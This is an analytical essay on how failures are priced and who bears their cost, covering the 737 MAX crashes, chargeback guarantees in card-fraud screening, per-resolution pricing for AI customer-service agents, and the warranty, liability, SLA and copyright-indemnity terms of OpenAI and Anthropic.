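Airlines have sometimes been able to buy protection against crashes. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. One operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018 and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

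Both crashes involved false data about the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The MAX has two sensors that measure it. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too steep, but MCAS read only one sensor at a time. When that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

The strict version of the rule against single failures did not cover MCAS's single sensor, because that version applies only to conditions that the manufacturer classifies as catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had rated unwanted MCAS activation as only "major". According to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020), Boeing assumed that pilots would cope with a malfunction, although most did not know that MCAS existed. After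 the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft.

Airlines buying the Boeing 737 MAX could pay extra for an angle-of-attack (AOA) indicator, a dial that shows the sensor data. A separate AOA Disagree alert lights up when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) established that this alert was standard equipment, although early news reports had described it as an extra too. A software error had made the alert work only on aircraft with the optional indicator, and fewer than 20% of the MAX jets delivered before the first crash had one.

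Bangkok Post's *Doomed jets lacked 2 features Boeing sold as extras* reported that, of the three US buyers, only American Airlines had both features. Southwest had chosen the alert and installed its own indicator above the pilots' heads. United had neither, and said its pilots used other data to fly the aircraft. Neither of the jets that crashed had the indicator or a working alert.

Price was probably not the main obstacle. Boeing would not say what the indicator cost, but one aviation analyst told the newspaper that the two features cost airlines "almost nothing" to install. An airline typically spent $800,000 to $2 million on all the options for a jet of this size, or about 5% of its final price.

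How much an airline should pay for a warning depends on how dangerous it thinks the aircraft is. Suppose a crash would cost the airline $500 million, the aircraft will fly 75,000 hours in its life, and the warning would halve the chance of a crash from bad sensor data. If such crashes happen once per billion flight hours, the warning is worth $18,750 over the aircraft's life. If they happen once per million hours, it is worth $18.75 million. An airline that trusted the certification would have used something like the first figure, and it had no way to know that the second might be closer to the truth.

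Boeing also withheld facts that would have helped. It discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, decided that safety did not depend on it, and put off the repair until 2020. One employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin to "know what they may be missing". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a flight manual that described a working alert. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 jets without a working alert.

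Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn't Work* (2019) reported that Boeing had not told the FAA about the fault either. An FAA official said Boeing waited 13 months to tell the agency, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Even customers who had asked for the alert could not rely on having a working one. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Southwest learned only after the Lion Air crash that its alerts had not been working.

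It is hard to say whether the alert would have saved either aircraft. It would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down, and Boeing maintained that the alert gave pilots only supplementary information. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing alert left the Lion Air crew less aware of their situation. A working alert might have helped more on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, because it could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor.

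The MAX is therefore strong evidence that airlines couldn't price this disaster, though it only weakly suggests that they don't care about rare disasters. There is also some evidence that buyers ask for safety equipment. Boeing first offered the indicator on the earlier 737 in 1999 because two airlines requested it, and made the alert standard in 2006 in response to another customer's request.

### What the crashes cost Boeing

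In January 2020, Boeing put the expected cost of the MAX crisis at more than $18 billion. That included $8.3 billion in compensation and concessions to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs, and about $4 billion for the suspension and slow restart of production. The estimate did not include lost future orders.

A year later, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Airlines received $1.77 billion of this, much of which Boeing had already counted in its earlier estimate. A fund for the victims' families received $500 million, and the fine was $243.6 million. Boeing settled most of the families' lawsuits separately, usually on confidential terms.

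Most of the cost Boeing disclosed came from the grounding. Regulators around the world stopped the MAX from flying after the second crash, and the FAA kept its order in place for 20 months. Airlines could count the days their jets stood idle and demand compensation for them. Without the order, Boeing would have paid far less, and airlines would have kept flying a dangerous aircraft, as they did for more than four months after the first crash.

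### Investigators, liability and insurance

After an airliner crash, an official investigator collects the evidence, whereas in a dispute over a cloud outage the provider often holds most of it. Under international rules, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft can take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, and US law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

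The Lion Air inquiry shows how thorough a crash investigation can be. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, NTSB investigators helped download the flight recorders, took apart a sensor that mechanics had removed before the fatal flight, and ran simulations. Indonesia's final report repeated seven NTSB recommendations and added 25 more, addressed to seven organizations including Lion Air, Boeing and the FAA. But the report came out a year after the crash, and a second MAX had crashed by then. Soon after the first crash, the FAA had estimated in a risk analysis that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

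The law also determines what an airline owes when a passenger dies in an accident on board. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers most international flights, the airline must pay proven damages up to a set limit even if it did nothing wrong. Since December 2024, that limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a currency unit of the International Monetary Fund), or roughly $200,000, per passenger. The airline also owes any damages above the limit unless it can prove that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

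An airline cannot lower these limits in its ticket conditions, because the treaty makes such terms void. The liability caps and sole-remedy clauses common in cloud contracts would therefore be unenforceable in an airline ticket. The airline can still try to recover its payments from a manufacturer, and families can sue the manufacturer directly. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian Airlines cases.

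The treaty did not cover Lion Air's flight because it was domestic. Indonesian law applied instead, with compensation of 1.25 billion rupiah per passenger, a little over $80,000 at the time.

One crash could bankrupt a small airline and leave it unable to compensate families, so the treaty requires governments to make airlines carry adequate insurance. The European Union sets the minimum cover at 250,000 special drawing rights per passenger. Several insurers usually share an airline's policy because one crash can lead to claims of hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurance protects the families, but it also means the airline does not pay most of those claims itself. Its financial reasons to avoid a crash are then mainly higher premiums, lost customers and disruption to its business.

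### Buyers or the law

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimate that the risk of death from flying fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. They also found that the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than 30 times the risk in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft models, so aircraft design cannot explain most of that difference. Differences in government oversight, training, airports and money probably explain some of it.

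Engines last longer and aircraft leave on time in large part because buyers measure and pay for both. Competition for their orders may also have prevented some crashes, since a manufacturer known for dangerous aircraft would struggle to sell them. Some safety equipment was also developed because airlines asked for it. But when regulators let buyers decide whether to protect against a rare disaster, many go without. Boeing has sold a backup fire extinguisher for the cargo hold as an optional extra, according to the Bangkok Post. Japan's regulators require all the country's airlines to buy it, but the FAA does not require one.

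Crashes are so rare mostly because of law and the public institutions that enforce it, although nobody has measured their exact share of the credit. Law also created much of the commercial penalty for failure, since Boeing's largest costs followed from a government order to ground the MAX. But regulation can fail, as it did with the MAX. Boeing itself assessed how severe an MCAS failure would be, the FAA did not correct its mistake, and the airlines had no independent way to find it.

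## Card-fraud guarantees and customer-service agents paid per resolved case

An online shop that uses a fraud-screening model learns of the model's mistakes within weeks, because cardholders complain to their banks. Airlines, by contrast, could not see the mistake in Boeing's safety analysis until two aircraft had crashed. Some fraud-screening vendors reimburse the shop for each mistake. Vendors of AI customer-service agents also tie their income to results, but when an agent fails, they usually lose only a fee of a dollar or two.

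### One order, from approval to reimbursement

When a thief pays online with a stolen card, the shop usually bears the loss. The real cardholder disputes the payment, and the bank takes the money back from the shop, which has already sent the goods. This is called a chargeback. Riskified, an Israeli company whose customers include Macy's and Shein, sells shops a "Chargeback Guarantee" that moves the loss to Riskified. Its competitor Signifyd sells a similar guarantee.

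Suppose a thief orders a $150 jacket from a shop that uses Riskified. Riskified's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, describes how such orders are handled. The shop's software sends Riskified hundreds of details about the order. Riskified's models compare them with past transactions from all the shops in its network, then immediately approve or decline the order. If they decline it, Riskified earns no fee, and the shop can still accept the order at its own risk. Here the models wrongly approve the order, Riskified charges a percentage of the order's value, and the shop ships the jacket.

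Three weeks later, the cardholder notices the payment and disputes it, and the bank withdraws $150 from the shop. The chargeback must come within about six months of the approval, and the shop typically has five days after learning of it to tell Riskified. Riskified then reimburses the $150. If Riskified later persuades the bank that the order was genuine, it keeps the recovered money.

Riskified usually reimburses the shop with credits on future invoices, much as cloud providers do, but its credit equals the full amount of the sale. At Riskified's average price, the fee on the jacket would be about 36 cents, so the payout is roughly 420 times the fee.

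Riskified's guarantee covers fraud, so the shop normally bears the loss when a customer disputes a payment because an order never arrived. Riskified has begun to cover some disputes that do not involve fraud. The guarantee does not cover orders that Riskified declined and the shop accepted anyway. The payout depends on the value of the order, so the shop gets nothing extra if it also loses a loyal customer because of the fraud.

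### What the guarantee costs

Riskified spent $143.2 million on chargebacks in 2025, after subtracting what it won back in disputes. That was 42% of its billings, up from 40% in 2024. Riskified also reports that it has historically had to pay out on about 0.1% of the guarantees it issues. Together, these figures imply an average fee of about 0.24% of the value of approved orders:

0.1% ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.24%

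A shop with $1 million of approved orders would therefore pay about $2,400 and get about $1,000 back.

Riskified sets each shop's fee individually, based on factors such as industry, region and past fraud. It also considers how many of its orders the shop submits, presumably because a shop could send only the suspicious ones.

Gift cards are riskier to sell than jackets because thieves can resell them quickly. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) reported that Raise, a gift card exchange, cut its chargeback rate from 0.53% to 0.29% with custom models from another fraud-screening company, Sardine. If all those chargebacks were covered fraud, a vendor that paid out 42% of its fees, as Riskified does, would have to charge the following.

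| Per $1 million of approved orders | Expected payout | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Riskified's average | $1,000 | $2,381 |
| Raise, with the new models | $2,900 | $6,905 |
| Raise, before the new models | $5,300 | $12,619 |

The better models would save a shop like Raise $5,714 in fees per million dollars of orders. A vendor with worse models would have to charge more or lose money, so shops can infer something about quality from the price of a guarantee, as Grossman's theory of warranties predicts.

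The fee pays for screening as well as the guarantee. For its accounts, Riskified estimates what it would have to pay someone else to take over its guarantees, using past chargebacks plus a risk premium based on insurers' profit margins. It assigned $148.5 million of its 2025 billings to the guarantee this way, about 4% more than it spent on chargebacks. Some shops pay a fixed fee per transaction for screening without a guarantee, and Riskified says that competitors typically charge less for unguaranteed decisions.

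Outsiders may soon find it harder to follow these numbers. MarketBeat reported that Riskified does not plan to publish its billings in future.

### Why card fraud suits a guarantee

Card fraud comes close to meeting the four conditions for pricing a failure. Card networks such as Visa define dispute categories in advance, including one for fraud in card-not-present purchases. The cardholder's bank makes the first ruling, so neither the shop nor the vendor decides whether the model failed. The vendor approved the order, so responsibility is clear. The loss cannot exceed the value of the order, which averages less than $200 at Riskified.

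Some fraud claims are still hard to verify. For example, a customer can receive a jacket and falsely tell the bank that a thief ordered it. But these disputes are small and numerous enough for a vendor to include their average cost in its price.

The total payout is more predictable when a vendor guarantees a large number of orders. If it guarantees a million orders of $150 each, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, it should expect 1,000 frauds and a payout of $150,000. About 95% of the time, the actual payout would fall within roughly 6% of that amount.

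Suppose each of the million decisions instead carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $150,000 loss. The expected payout is the same, but there is a 37% chance of no loss and a 26% chance of two or more. The vendor could screen several million orders and still have little idea whether its estimate of the risk was right.

Riskified also benefits from quick feedback, since more than 90% of its chargebacks occur within 90 days of the purchase. The company can use them to retrain its models, decline similar orders and adjust its forecasts while most of the year's orders are still to come.

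### Good orders that the vendor would rather reject

A vendor that pays for every fraud it approves has a reason to be too cautious. Suppose the jacket cost the shop $105, so that a genuine sale earns it $45, and a particular order has a 2% chance of being fraudulent. Without a guarantee, the shop's expected profit from accepting it is:

0.98 × $45 − 0.02 × $105 = $42

The shop should accept this order, and any other with less than a 30% chance of fraud. But the vendor collects only 36 cents for approving it, against an expected payout of $3. Any order with more than a 0.24% chance of fraud, taken on its own, loses the vendor money.

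Riskified argues that charging only for approved orders gives it an incentive to approve as many as it safely can. That is true of very safe orders, but the fee is far too small to make this order worth approving.

Contracts deal with this by setting a minimum approval rate. Riskified says its minimums are typically higher than the rates shops achieved on their own. It also deducts adjustments for "minimum service level agreements" from its revenue, which suggests it pays something when it misses them. If a contract requires the vendor to approve 95% of orders, the vendor's best strategy is to reject the riskiest 5%, which may be close to what the shop wants.

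A minimum approval rate limits how many orders the vendor rejects, but it doesn't compensate the shop for any particular mistake. A declined order never leads to a chargeback, so the shop usually can't prove that the customer was honest. The shop loses $45 on each honest customer it turns away, and may lose that customer's future business. The guarantee therefore covers fraudulent orders that the model approves, but not honest orders that it declines.

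### When many approvals fail together

Fraud losses are not really independent, because criminals who find a weakness in a model will use it repeatedly. They may place thousands of orders before the first cardholder complains. If 50,000 fraudulent orders of $200 each got through, they would cost the vendor $10 million, or about 7% of what Riskified spent on chargebacks in 2025.

Riskified could absorb a loss of that size. It says that large fraud attacks usually affect a single shop or industry, and that it looks for unusual patterns as orders arrive. It also lowers a shop's approval rate when the orders look riskier. This protects Riskified, but during a wave of fraud the shop bears some of the cost in lost sales.

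A weakness that affected many shops at once would be more serious. At the end of 2025, Riskified had $60.8 billion of guarantees outstanding and $297.6 million in cash, deposits and short-term investments. That would cover about 0.5% of the guarantees, or five times the historical rate. A shop would also have trouble using its credits if the vendor went bankrupt.

Riskified's *Form 6-K* (2026) shows that its reserves fell to $223.6 million by the end of June 2026. The company spent $63.9 million buying back its own shares in the second quarter alone. An insurer would have to satisfy a regulator that it held enough capital to pay its claims. Riskified warns investors that a regulator could classify it as an insurer, which might raise its costs or restrict the guarantee. The guarantee looks a lot like insurance as California defines it, although it also resembles a warranty because Riskified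 promises to stand behind its own decisions.

Costs can rise quickly even without a disaster. In the second quarter of 2026, the value of the orders Riskified reviewed rose 13% from a year earlier, but the cost of providing its services, mostly chargebacks, rose 30%. The soccer World Cup was probably part of the reason. Riskified said the tournament increased ticket sales, and tickets and travel have historically been a high-risk category for the company.

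### Paying an agent for each case it resolves

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched an AI agent called Fin in 2023 at $0.99 for each query it resolved and was still charging that in 2025. Its competitor Zendesk charged $1.50 per resolution for customers who committed to a volume in advance and $2 for those who did not. Sierra, a start-up that builds agents for large companies, negotiates its prices privately. It can also charge for other results, such as persuading a customer not to cancel, and in most cases it charges nothing if the agent leaves the problem unresolved. Salesforce launched its Agentforce product in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the agent solved the problem.

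Charging per resolution gives the vendor a good reason to fix common failures. Suppose a business gets 100,000 queries a month and pays $0.99 for each one the agent resolves. At a 65% resolution rate, the vendor earns $64,350 a month. If the rate falls to 55%, the vendor earns $9,900 less. The business notices the problem too, because its staff have 10,000 more queries to answer.

The vendor's counting rule determines what it can charge for. Intercom has counted a query as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Counting the second group is convenient because few customers bother to confirm, but a customer who leaves may have given up or believed a wrong answer. Zendesk has used a language model to check whether the agent resolved the query. Such a check can catch an answer that doesn't address the question, but it can't reliably catch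 a false statement about company policy unless the model doing the checking has the correct policy.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and apply for the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline did not allow this and refused to pay. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had said and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The passenger had received a clear answer and bought his tickets, so a vendor using a rule like Intercom's could well have counted the query as resolved.

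An agent can also repeat the same mistake to many people. In April 2025, a bug began logging out users of Cursor, a programming tool, when they switched between computers. Cursor's AI support agent told some users who asked that this was a new policy. There was no such policy, but some users cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected the answer.

### An unpaid fee and a paid loss

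Suppose one in 50,000 resolved queries contains a wrong answer that costs the business $5,000. With 65,000 resolved queries a month, this happens 1.3 times a month on average and costs the business $6,500. Even if the business notices every such answer and refuses to pay for it, the vendor loses only $1.29 a month. If the customers believe the answers and leave satisfied, the vendor loses nothing.

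The vendor therefore has little financial reason to prevent these mistakes, apart from protecting its reputation, much like a cloud host that owes only a service credit. An extra check that cost $1,300 a month and halved the mistakes would save the business $3,250 but save the vendor at most 64 cents in fees.

Charging per resolution can give vendors a reason to let their agents answer too many risky questions. Suppose customers of a home insurer ask whether their policy covers a burst pipe. The agent gets this wrong 1% of the time, and each mistake costs the insurer $5,000, an average of $50 per answer. A member of staff would get it right for $8 worth of time. The insurer should therefore want the agent to hand these questions over, but the vendor earns $0.99 if the agent answers and nothing if it hands the question over. Fraud-screening vendors, by contrast, have a reason to be too cautious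 and reject too many good orders.

| | Card-fraud guarantee | Fee per resolved query |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the system failed | The cardholder's bank, under the card network's rules | Usually the vendor, under its own counting rule |
| Example of a failure | A fraudulent $150 order | A wrong answer that costs $5,000 |
| What the vendor loses | $150 | $0.99 at most |
| What the vendor gains from too much caution | Fewer payouts | Nothing, and it loses fees |

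Performance guarantees do not necessarily close this gap. Intercom has advertised one worth up to $1 million for Fin, but it applies to the agent's overall performance, not the damage from a particular answer. A guaranteed resolution rate would not help much either, because the 1.3 very costly answers in the example above make up about 0.001% of the month's queries, too few to affect the rate noticeably. Those answers even count toward the target if the customers leave satisfied.

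A vendor could offer to cover the losses and charge more. If one in 50,000 resolved queries led to a $5,000 mistake, full cover would add 10 cents to the $0.99 fee, before any premium for risk. Many businesses would probably pay that. But if the true rate is one in 5,000, cover adds $1 per query and roughly doubles the price. A fraud-screening vendor can estimate its rate from chargebacks, which banks report. A customer-service vendor would need someone to find and record the wrong answers, including those that customers believed.

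## What OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers

Many companies that sell AI agents rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for the text it processes. A company that wanted to cover its customers' losses from wrong answers would want the developer to share the cost, but the developers' published terms almost entirely rule that out. Neither developer promises correct answers, though OpenAI promises some customers a level of uptime and both promise to deal with copyright suits.

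### Wrong answers

Businesses that buy directly from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agree to its *Commercial Terms of Service*. The terms take effect when a customer accepts them or first uses the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. Anthropic provides outputs "as is" and makes no warranty that they are accurate, complete or error-free. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should check it first. They must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

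Suppose a wholesaler builds a purchasing agent on Claude and has paid Anthropic $60,000 over the past twelve months. The agent misreads a price list and orders 900 garden benches instead of 90. The wholesaler loses $80,000 reselling the surplus and another $150,000 in profit on an order it now has no room to store. Anthropic promised nothing about the agent's decisions, so the wholesaler probably has no claim. Even if it could prove negligence, it would recover at most $60,000 of its $230,000 loss, because the terms exclude lost profits and cap other damages at twelve months' fees.

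OpenAI goes slightly further, warranting in its Services Agreement of May 2025 that its services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation. For example, the documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model can take in 1,050,000 tokens at once. (A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word.) A customer could claim a breach if the model rejected every prompt half that long, but the service would still match its documentation if the model accepted a long contract and misreported a clause on page 300.

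A customer would have a hard time arguing that published test scores also count as documentation. OpenAI's definition includes any documentation it makes public, but OpenAI also states that it does not warrant that outputs will be accurate.

A newer version of this agreement is dated December 1, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. It was still current in late October, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which quotes its exclusion of lost profits and describes a cap of twelve months' fees. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) quotes OpenAI's refusal to warrant accuracy. All three terms match the earlier version.

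OpenAI promises more about security. Under the 2025 agreement, it must follow a written list of security measures, and customers can ask for an independent auditor's report once a year. If OpenAI breaks this promise, the customer can claim consequential losses, though the cap still applies.

The 2025 agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to their applications or content, and "content" includes outputs. If a hardware store's chatbot gave a homeowner bad advice about wiring and the homeowner sued OpenAI over the resulting fire, the store would, on a plain reading, have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from its customers, which covers claims about their inputs and about uses that break its rules, but not about outputs in general.

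Both developers offer even less for beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for these features at $1,000, however much the customer has spent.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises accurate outputs | No | No |
| Promises that the service matches its documentation | No | Yes |
| Liability cap | Past twelve months' fees | Past twelve months' fees |
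| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct, the customer's bills |
| Liability for beta features | $1,000 at most | None |

### Agents that act for the customer

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section on agents, some of which OpenAI calls "dots". These terms override the Services Agreement where the two conflict. The user decides what access and authority an agent gets and is responsible for what it does. The user must supervise it as closely as the possible consequences require and promptly raise payment errors with the bank or payment provider.

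Suppose an office manager gives an agent the company card and asks it to book flights for a conference. The agent books the wrong month, and the $4,000 fare is nonrefundable. OpenAI owes nothing under these terms. The bank may well refuse to reverse the charge, because the company let the agent use the card.

Anthropic's terms have no separate section on agents, so its customers remain responsible for evaluating outputs before they use them. Someone can easily read a draft letter before sending it, but this kind of review is harder for an agent that acts as it goes. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking takes more than eight hours, and the agent may not save any labor.

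OpenAI also sells versions of ChatGPT for health care and finance, where mistakes can be especially harmful, but it doesn't give these buyers a stronger promise about accuracy. It says health care users should always verify the information and must not base decisions about a patient mainly on the output. Finance users remain responsible for their decisions, and OpenAI warns them that the data may be inaccurate, delayed or out of date.

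### Paying for speed and uptime

OpenAI sells access to the same model at several prices. Its Batch and Flex options, for work that can wait, cost half the standard rate. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a premium option, called Priority processing until July 30, 2026, that produces answers faster and more consistently. This option has a 99.9% uptime SLA on every model listed. Some older models also have a speed SLA, but the seven models from GPT-6 onward do not.

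OpenAI's price list and help pages give the standard rates. Fast mode costs exactly twice as much for each of these models.

| Model | Standard price per million input tokens | Fast mode price | Uptime SLA | Speed SLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $20.00 | 99.9% | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $4.00 | 99.9% | None |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.20 | 99.9% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $8.00 | 99.9% | More than 80 tokens a second, 99% of the time |

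Customers can choose Fast mode for each request without reserving anything in advance. A request to GPT-6 Astra with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 15 cents at the standard rate, 30 cents in Fast mode and 7.5 cents in a batch. A business could use Fast mode for customers waiting on the phone and run its overnight reports in a batch. If it moved a tenth of its spending from the standard rate to Fast mode, its bill would rise by 10%.

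This is close to the menu that Chao and Wilson proposed for electricity, since computing capacity also runs short at busy times. But Fast mode uses the same model, so paying for it doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* includes a graphic that puts ordinary pay-as-you-go service at 99.5% uptime. That allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes at the higher-priced tier's 99.9%. If both uptime figures were exact, a business that spent $10,000 a month at standard rates could pay another $10,000 to avoid 2.9 hours of downtime, or about $3,500 an hour, though some of that money pays for speed. Even 99.9% is a weaker promise than Google's 99.99% for Spanner in a single region.

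If a customer's use of fast mode grows too quickly, OpenAI may handle the extra requests at standard priority. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, gives more explicit terms for its own version. It may move priority requests to the standard tier when a customer's traffic grows by more than 50% in under 15 minutes, or when too many customers want priority at once. It bills those requests at the standard rate. Microsoft calls its speed figure a "target".

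OpenAI offers Scale Tier and Reserved Tier to larger buyers that it classes as Enterprise customers. Scale Tier covers models older than GPT-5.6. The customer buys a fixed number of tokens per minute for at least 30 days and gets SLAs for 99.9% uptime and for speed. OpenAI judges speed by the median request in each five-minute interval, so nearly half the requests can be slower than the promised speed without counting against OpenAI.

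For GPT-5.4, a unit of 50,000 tokens a minute costs $300 a day, or $9,000 for 30 days. A customer who used every token would pay $4.17 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 in Fast mode. Scale Tier is therefore cheaper only for customers who use more than 83% of their capacity around the clock, and a business whose traffic drops at night would rarely reach that level.

For newer models, OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets customers reserve capacity in dollars per minute. A customer who reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 pays the other 75 cents at ordinary rates. The reserved capacity is meant to stay available at peak times, when a shortage could push a request out of a priority queue.

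Anthropic used to sell something similar, called Priority Tier, to customers who committed to a certain capacity for one to twelve months. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, the tier "targets" 99.5% uptime but does not cover several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Standard customers get "best-effort availability", with no uptime percentage.

### How often the models are up

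Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (May 2026) cites Anthropic's own status data for the Claude API, which businesses use to connect their software to Claude. The API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April. Uptime Institute considers that substandard for business services.

| | Availability | Downtime over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API, early 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
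| Anthropic's Priority Tier target | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| OpenAI's Fast mode SLA | 99.9% | 2.2 hours |
| Three largest cloud providers, 2024 average | 99.97% | 39 minutes |

The first figure covers the whole API, so customers with priority may have fared better. Anthropic would understandably hesitate to promise 99.9% to everyone, since it would have missed that target in at least one of the three months.

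OpenAI had similar trouble in 2025. Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*, published shortly after Amazon's October outage, reported that both developers had struggled to keep uptime above 99% over the previous year. Engineers at the two companies blamed rapid growth and the specialized chips that run the models, which fail more often than ordinary processors and are harder to swap for one another. They expected good engineering to fix most of this. An SLA could speed up those fixes by making downtime cost the developer money, though the cloud cases suggest small credits would add little to the pressure from unhappy customers.

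Uptime also doesn't measure declines in model performance. In August 2025, three configuration errors caused a series of problems at Anthropic, and its models' performance deteriorated. Runtime reported that the company's engineers had trouble understanding how this had happened because their tests were not suited to continuous monitoring. Many had been designed for use during training and could take hours to run.

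### Cover for copyright claims

Both developers make one large promise about outputs. If an outsider sues a business customer claiming that an output infringes copyright or certain other intellectual property rights, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages. The liability cap does not apply to this promise. Anthropic also covers claims about the data it used to train its models.

Suppose a training company pays $2,000 a year for a model and uses it to write a safety manual. The manual contains four pages of a published textbook, and a court awards the publisher $300,000. The developer pays the full amount, 150 times the annual fee. If the manual instead gave the wrong voltage for a machine and the training company had to pay a client $300,000 for the damage, the company would probably recover nothing from the developer, and at most $2,000.

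The exclusions narrow the promise considerably. Both developers exclude claims where the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing, or where the claim arose from material the customer supplied. Both also exclude trademark claims over outputs used in trade, so a business that asks a model for a product name and gets a competitor's is not covered. Anthropic excludes claims over the use of a patented invention that appears in an output. OpenAI excludes cases where the customer switched off or ignored its filters or citation features, and it gives no indemnity for beta features or for voices generated from text prompts.

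The two companies treat edited outputs differently. Anthropic withdraws its cover only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes. If the training company added its own headings to the manual, Anthropic would still have to cover the copied pages. OpenAI excludes outputs that someone has "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. Read literally, this exclusion could remove the cover from almost any finished document. An arbitrator might well read it more narrowly, but a customer can't be sure of that.

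The developers could promise to cover copyright claims but not to guarantee accuracy because copyright infringement has a legal definition and a long record of court decisions, whereas an answer can be wrong in countless ways. The indemnity also applies only when an outsider brings a claim, and the developer pays the amount awarded by a court or agreed to by the developer in a settlement. A customer therefore can't easily invent or exaggerate the loss, as it could when reporting its own losses from a bad answer.

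Fault is also easier to assign. The developer chose the training data, and the customer usually cannot inspect it. The exclusions remove most of the risks the customer controls. But when an answer is wrong, the developer can reply that the customer should have checked it, as the contract requires.

Copyright cover is probably also much cheaper to provide than cover for mistakes, because most outputs are never seen by anyone who could sue over them. Suppose one customer in 20,000 is sued each year, at an average cost of $300,000. The developer would pay an average of $15 per customer a year. For the customer-service business that resolved 65,000 queries a month, with a $5,000 mistake in one of every 50,000, covering the mistakes would cost $78,000 a year.

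These rates are invented, and copyright risk also includes rare, large losses. If a court found that a developer had trained a model illegally, many of its customers could face claims at once. But rights holders have more reason to sue a developer worth billions than to pursue its customers one by one, so the developer would face most of that risk even without the indemnity. It already needs lawyers for such cases, and controlling its customers' defense lets it make the same arguments in all of them.

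Under the indemnity, developers accept uncapped liability for one kind of bad output, so they can't argue that model outputs are too unpredictable for any promise at all. The obstacles to broader promises must lie in the other kinds of failure.

### The same terms one step down

A shop often buys its agent from a software company that uses another company's model. Commercetools, which sells software for running online shops, commits to 99.0% availability for its agents in a separate SLA, the *Standard Service Level Agreement for AI Agents*. In the initial period after general release, it promises only commercially reasonable efforts to reach that figure.

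The agent counts as available if it accepts a properly formed request and returns a response in the right format, without a server error. Availability "does not cover output correctness, task success, or latency". If a shopper asks whether a discontinued sofa is in stock and the agent wrongly says it will arrive on Tuesday, the request still counts as a success as long as the response is in the right format.

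Commercetools also excludes unavailability caused by other companies' AI models, including changes in how the models behave and inaccurate outputs. If the model behind a shop's agent goes down for ten hours while commercetools' own systems work normally, the agent is useless for that time, but the outage does not reduce measured availability.

Commercetools has a fair reason for this. It can't repair another company's model, and if its supplier's terms are like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, it can't recover much from that supplier either. The deployer, the business that uses the agent, therefore carries the risk. It may also have to compensate a customer who got a wrong answer, as Air Canada did over its chatbot.

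### What a large buyer can change

Large customers can negotiate for more than the published terms. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form takes priority over the general terms, so it could include a special promise about the model's behavior. Such deals are mostly private, and some customers may already have one.

One negotiated contract is public. In April 2026, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, approved a version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for government buyers. OpenAI dropped mandatory arbitration, automatic renewal and the requirement that customers indemnify it. It also agreed not to materially change the terms without a signed agreement. This version removes the liability cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence, so the cap might not apply if a bad output hurt someone.

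The accuracy terms did not change. OpenAI warrants only that the service matches its documentation, and the government is "solely responsible" for evaluating whether outputs are accurate. Liability for most other claims is still capped at twelve months' fees.

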